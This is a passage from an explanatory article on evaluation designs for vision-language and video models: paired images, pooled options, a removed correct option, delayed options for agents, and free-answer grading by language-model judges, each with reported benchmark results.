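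When Munot filled a list with five identical copies of a correct option, two of the three models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. A model can therefore score higher with the list and still have a strong position bias.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, combine the formats to keep the benefits of both. Their method, Runoff, works in two steps:

1. It asks a yes/no question about each option and keeps the leading ones, at least three, that together hold 99% of the probability.
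2. It shows these options as a list in every rotation, starting from their yes/no ranking, and averages the results.

Runoff does not use the original order of the options. On two open models, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers with a single list, 9.3% with the average over rotations, and none with Runoff. With 20 options, accuracy was 73.0% for a single list, 74.5% for the average over rotations and 73.8% for Runoff. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of ten-option exam questions, Runoff trailed the average over rotations by 1.5 points on one model and 3.1 on the other, because its first step more often dropped the correct option.

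Unlike Hu and Liu's method, Runoff always ends by comparing the leading options, even when one is clearly ahead. Because those options still appear together, Runoff is better suited to getting answers from a model than to testing for shortcuts. With 20 options, the model reads as few as 29 options in total under Runoff, compared with 400 for a full set of rotations, but the savings are small on short lists. A four-option visual item needs at least seven prompts, each with the image, while circular evaluation needs four.

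## Other designs: paired images, pooled options, delayed options and free answers

Asking about each option separately changes how many options a model sees at once, but not the picture or the options. An evaluator can also pair each question with a second picture, mix the options of several questions, show the options only at the end, or leave them out. These designs remove different shortcuts, and most take more work than writing a new prompt.

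### Two images for every question

A model that answers from the wording alone gives the same answer whichever picture comes with the question. In a paired-image test, each question therefore comes with two pictures that have different answers, so such a model always gets one of them wrong. For the ginger item, the second photograph could show someone holding the knife in the right hand:

| Question | First photograph | Second photograph |
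|---|---|---|
| Is the knife in the left hand? | Yes | No |
| Is the knife in the right hand? | No | Yes |

*NaturalBench* (2024) is a benchmark of such groups, each with two images and two questions. Its English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, of which 5,800 are yes/no and 1,800 offer two options. It uses three scores besides ordinary accuracy:

| Score | What the model has to get right | Random answers | Same answer every time |
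|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | One question about one image | 50% | 50% |
| Question accuracy | One question for both images | 25% | 0% |
| Image accuracy | Both questions about one image | 25% | 0% |
| Group accuracy | All four combinations | 6.25% | 0% |

The second question also catches a model that looks at the picture but ignores what the question asks.

Suitable pictures are hard to find. The researchers searched captioned photographs for pairs in which CLIP or BLIP-2, a similar model, matched one image with the other's caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two images, and the researchers kept an item only if two annotators agreed on its answer.

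The researchers tested whether the answers could be predicted from the text alone by training GPT-3.5, a text-only model, on the questions and answers from half of the benchmark and testing it on the other half. It did no better than chance. With the same procedure on six older benchmarks, it scored well above chance, and sometimes as high as a small VLM trained with the images.

People scored above 90% on NaturalBench, and GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower in 2024. Some of that gap comes from the scoring rule. A model that gets each combination right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right only 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

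More recent group scores come from Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, who tested five open models with the question before or after the image:

| Model | Question first | Image first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% |

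When the question came before the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to everything. This gave it a group score of zero on NaturalBench, but 50% on POPE, an ordinary yes/no benchmark about the objects in a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's group score on NaturalBench rose to 37.4% when the image and the question each appeared twice in the prompt. These models are all fairly small, so the leading models of late 2026 may be much closer to human performance.

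A model that can tell the two pictures apart may still get a low group score, because a strong yes-bias can make it answer yes to both. *NaturalBench* reports that models often repeat an answer across images and that correcting for this can make a large difference. Comparing the probability of "yes" for the two pictures would distinguish this bias from a failure to see the difference, much as the highest-yes score does for options.

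Another limit of the design is that a model may need only a rough impression to tell the pictures apart. Choosing pairs partly by CLIP's mistakes may also have made the benchmark harder for models than for people, since many open VLMs of the time used CLIP's image encoder.

### Pooling the options of several questions

Pooling makes existing items harder without new pictures or new distractors. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, take several questions about the same image, video or subject, merge their options into one shuffled list, and ask the model to assign one option to each question. It may use each option only once. Three questions about a cooking video might be:

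- What is the person holding? (knife, spoon, peeler, grater)
- What is on the chopping board? (ginger, carrot, garlic, potato)
- What is next to the board? (bowl, towel, kettle, salt)

In the original format, a model can choose the knife by rejecting a spoon, a peeler and a grater, but when the options are pooled, it also has to reject a towel and a kettle, either of which somebody might be holding.

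With $N$ questions and $M$ options in the pool, a random assignment is completely right with probability

$$\frac{(M-N)!}{M!}$$

For the cooking video, the chance of guessing all three answers correctly from the pooled options is $9!/12!$, or one in 1,320, compared with one in 64 for three separate four-option items. For five four-option questions, pooling lowers the chance from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million.

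Those odds assume that the guesser cannot tell which options belong to which question. If one question asks how many slices there are and another asks which hand holds the knife, anyone can match the options to the questions, and the odds return to those of separate items. On QuALITY, a text benchmark about long articles, between 82% and 97% of the models' choices came from the question's own four options. The real chance level is therefore much closer to the ordinary one than the formula suggests.

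Eltahir and colleagues call the loss from pooling the elimination credit:

$$\text{elimination credit} = \text{multiple-choice accuracy} - \text{pooled accuracy}$$

Their reasoning is that a model that recognises the right answer will still choose it from a longer list, provided that no other option in the pool also answers the question. On MMMU-Pro, they pooled three ten-option questions at a time, and nine open VLMs lost between 0.06 and 0.18, or 6 to 18 points. These four models cover the range:

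| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3% | 41.1% | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.2% | 36.3% | 10.9 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.6% | 22.1% | 17.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 26.9% | 6.4 points |

InternVL3-8B fell from fourth place to last.

The name "elimination credit" is too strong, because it implies that a model either recognises an answer or finds it by elimination. In signal detection theory, a model picks the option with the most evidence, so each extra wrong option is another chance for a mistake. A model that scores 51.3% with ten equally tempting options would score about 32% with 30. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell by about half as much, presumably because many of the extra options were easy to dismiss. Competition between options could therefore explain the whole drop.

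The pooled prompt is also longer and asks for several answers at once, which might lower scores by itself. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the correct options and the size of the pool, but replaced every distractor with the correct answer to a question from another group. Seven VLMs averaged 39.5% on ordinary MMMU-Pro items, 27.7% with the normal pool and 79.8% with the unrelated options. The long list and multiple questions therefore don't explain the low scores with the normal pool.

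The format could still lower accuracy slightly despite that large gain, because the change also removed each question's own distractors. Another experiment, on the RACE reading tests, kept those distractors. Five open models averaged 89.1% on ordinary items, 71.6% when the pooled questions shared a passage, and 77.5% when they came from different passages. Most of the loss therefore remained when the extra options came from other passages. Some of it may be due to the format, but the prompts with several passages were also longer, which could have lowered accuracy too.

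Pooling hardly affects what a model can answer without the picture. When the researchers withheld the images from MMMU-Pro, accuracy fell by a relative 35% with the ordinary options and 36% with the pooled ones. Options written for the same question still resemble one another in the pool, so a model may be able to spot the central one.

The method needs fewer prompts than ordinary multiple choice, though each prompt must include every picture in the group. The evaluator also has to check for options written for one question that correctly answer another. Automatic screening flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this problem.

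### Taking the right option away

In a multiple-choice question, one of the listed options is normally correct. Evaluators can test how much a model relies on this by deleting the correct option and allowing "none" as an answer. Eltahir and colleagues did this with MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of medical images, where they removed the correct option from one question in each group of three. The nine VLMs still chose a listed option for 96% to 100% of the questions whose answer was missing.

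How the prompt offers "none" greatly affects error rates. On QuALITY, Qwen3-32B gave an answer to 99% of the questions that had no correct answer when the options were pooled and only the instructions mentioned "none". It did so for 52% when an ordinary list included an option stating that none of the answers was correct. But including that option also led the model to reject 11% of the questions that did have a correct answer, compared with 0% in the pool. An evaluator should therefore report both kinds of error and the exact prompt.

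Liu and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in MMLU-Pro and MMMU. After the change, the written reasoning and the final letter disagreed in 50% of replies, up from 18%. In one example, the model concluded in its reasoning that the answer was "forest", which was no longer in the list, and then chose "home". Models also often chose the letter that had been correct in the original item, so they may have memorized the published answer key.

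### Holding the options back until the end

Some models answer questions about long videos as agents: they take many steps, choosing each time whether to search a set of captions, look at particular frames or give an answer. A list of options could help such an agent before it answers, by telling it what to look for. Piercy and colleagues tested this with a method called Option-Delayed Replay:

1. The agent gets the question without options, searches the video and gives a free answer.
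2. The evaluator saves every step.
3. The evaluator restores the search as it stood just before the answer, reveals the options and makes the agent choose one.

They ran three agents on six benchmarks. Deep Video Discovery (DVD) relies on captions of the video, and Active Video Perception (AVP) does not. The third agent, Gaia, is a closed system and apparently the researchers' own, since they call it their primary loop and do not publish how it works. LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos, had the largest change of all:

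| Agent on LVBench | Options from the start | Options at the end | Free answer matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 73.7% | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| AVP | 76.3% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Gaia | 82.3% | 79.2% | 67.8% |

In all 18 pairings of agent and benchmark, the score with the options at the end was within 3.4 points of the normal score, so the list did little to help the search. For the last column, a language model that had not seen the video picked the option closest to the agent's free answer. This score came from the same search but was lower in 17 of the 18 pairings, so most of the list's advantage arose when the agent answered.

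Revealing the options halfway through slightly changed how the agents searched the video. Caption searches rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of the next steps, and looking at frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. They did not stop earlier or turn to different parts of the video.

Delayed options keep grading simple and add only one call per item if the evaluator has already saved the search. But they do not make the final choice any harder to game, because the agent still sees the whole list before choosing. It can still favor a long or central option, rule out weak distractors, or reconsider its notes in light of the options.

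An evaluator can also delay the options for a model that is not an agent. Rosenthal and colleagues had VLMs write a free answer, then showed them that answer along with the options. Most models scored higher than with free answers alone, but their scores still depended on the format of the list.

### Turning options into free answers

Dropping the option list removes every cue in it, and there may be many. Chandak and colleagues trained a small text-only model to pick the correct option on MMMU-Pro from the options alone. It reached 51% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

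Many questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Liu and colleagues judged that only 44.1% of MMMU questions could stand alone. Their method, ReVeL, rewrites the others as well, and sorts all the questions by how a program can grade them:

| Type of answer | Grading | EMMA | MMMU | MME-RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Fixed rule | 39.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
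| Keyword | List of accepted wordings | 6.6% | 33.5% | 55.7% |
| True or False for each option | Comparison with the key | 50.3% | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| Short free answer | Language model | 4.1% | 17.0% | 28.4% |

For example, the accepted wordings for a question about a car's maker are "BMW", "BMW AG" and "Bayerische Motoren Werke". On a sample of 600 replies, this mixture of rules and a language model graded 98.5% correctly, against 97.3% for a language model alone. It also marked fewer wrong answers as correct.

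Every model scored lower on the rewritten questions. GPT-5's score fell from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU and from 57.8% to 42.4% on MME-RealWorld, a benchmark of everyday scenes. Liu and colleagues describe such differences as inflation of the multiple-choice score, but the third type of question should be counted separately. It keeps most of the cues in the option list, and the model apparently has to judge every statement correctly. Guessing True or False at random gets all five statements right one time in 32, while guessing among five options is right one time in five. This stricter scoring could explain much of the fall on EMMA, where half of the questions are of this type.

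*DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, also converts multiple-choice benchmarks to free answers, and uses circular evaluation where that is impossible. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Lucky guesses alone can't explain this drop, because a model that knew 40.5% of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest would score only about 55%.

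Training on multiple-choice questions can widen the gap further. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, its average multiple-choice score over four benchmarks rose from 43.7% to 47.8%, but its free-answer score fell from 28.5% to 24.7%. When they trained it on rewritten questions instead, the multiple-choice score rose to 46.8% and the free-answer score to 34.0%. A gain on multiple choice after multiple-choice training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to answer more questions.

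### Who grades a free answer

A language model can grade a free answer by judging whether it is correct or by comparing it with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call the second method answer matching and found it much more reliable. On competition mathematics, where an exact rule supplied the true grades, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with those grades was 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model hundreds of times smaller reached 0.97 with the reference. On text-only exam questions, the better models used for answer matching agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

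Answer matching suits questions with one right answer. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the items in their two exam benchmarks to get such questions. They also did not test whether a model could get the grader to accept a vague reply or several answers at once. The total cost was similar to that of multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions than to free ones.

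Video questions are harder to grade, because the reference answer is often a whole sentence that somebody wrote as an option. Piercy and colleagues had two language models rate Gemini 3.6 Flash's free answers from 0 to 100, and counted a rating of at least 80 as correct:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Free, rated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Free, rated by GPT-5.4-mini | Free, matched to an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
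| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

By Claude's ratings, scores on EgoSchema fall by 58 points, but little of that fall seems to come from poor understanding. Matching the same answers to the options brings back 51 of the points, so most of the answers evidently contained enough to single out the correct option, even though they left out some of its details. On LVBench, matching brings back only 4 of the 20 points lost.

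Matched scores have their own biases. The matching model is given the options, so a vague answer can earn credit when the distractors are far from it. Matching can also lower scores. The matching model found no suitable option for 12.6% of the LVBench answers, and those count as wrong. A model that had to choose from four options would get about a quarter of those questions right by luck, adding about three points to its score.

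Changing the judge moved the average rating of the same answers by up to 14.7 points. The threshold for counting an answer as correct mattered even more. Averaged across all the systems and both judges, free answers scored 13.0 points below multiple choice with a threshold of 50, 29.1 points below at 80 and 42.2 points below at 90. Readers need to know the judge, the threshold and the rating instructions to interpret a published gap between the two formats.

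Piercy and colleagues also cite VideoEval-Pro, a benchmark for long videos, as evidence of a large gap between the formats. A smaller test supports this for weaker models. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) asked three open models to describe a character's outfits in the order they appeared. InternVL2 scored 38.0% with options and 13.0% without, and none of the three models' 151 free answers was fully correct. The test had only about 50 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but in most of its failures InternVL2 described outfits that were not in the video.

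The two formats can also rank models differently. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the rankings of seven VLMs using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. At 0.52, the two formats put about three quarters of the model pairs in the same order, and at 0.09 only slightly more than half. Errors by the judge may account for some of the disagreement, since the researchers did not check the judge on every dataset.

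Free-answer benchmarks need a blind test as much as multiple-choice ones do, because a model may answer without using the picture. VQA-v2, the rebalanced dataset by Goyal and colleagues, has no answer options, yet *DatBench* reports that models could answer more than 70% of its questions without the image.

### Choosing a design

The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim about the model:

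| Design | Claim that a good score can support | What may still raise or lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Paired images | The model's answers depend on both the picture and the question | Rough differences between the pictures; yes-bias |
| Pooled options | The model can find the answer among more alternatives than its own list contained | General knowledge; options that fit two questions |
| Correct option removed | The model notices when no option is right | The way the prompt offers "none" |
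| Delayed options | The agent found enough evidence without the options to guide its search | Every cue in the list at the final choice |
| Free answer matched to an option | The answer contains enough to single out the correct option | Weak distractors; answers that match no option |
| Free answer compared with a reference | The model can produce the answer itself | General knowledge; the judge and its threshold |
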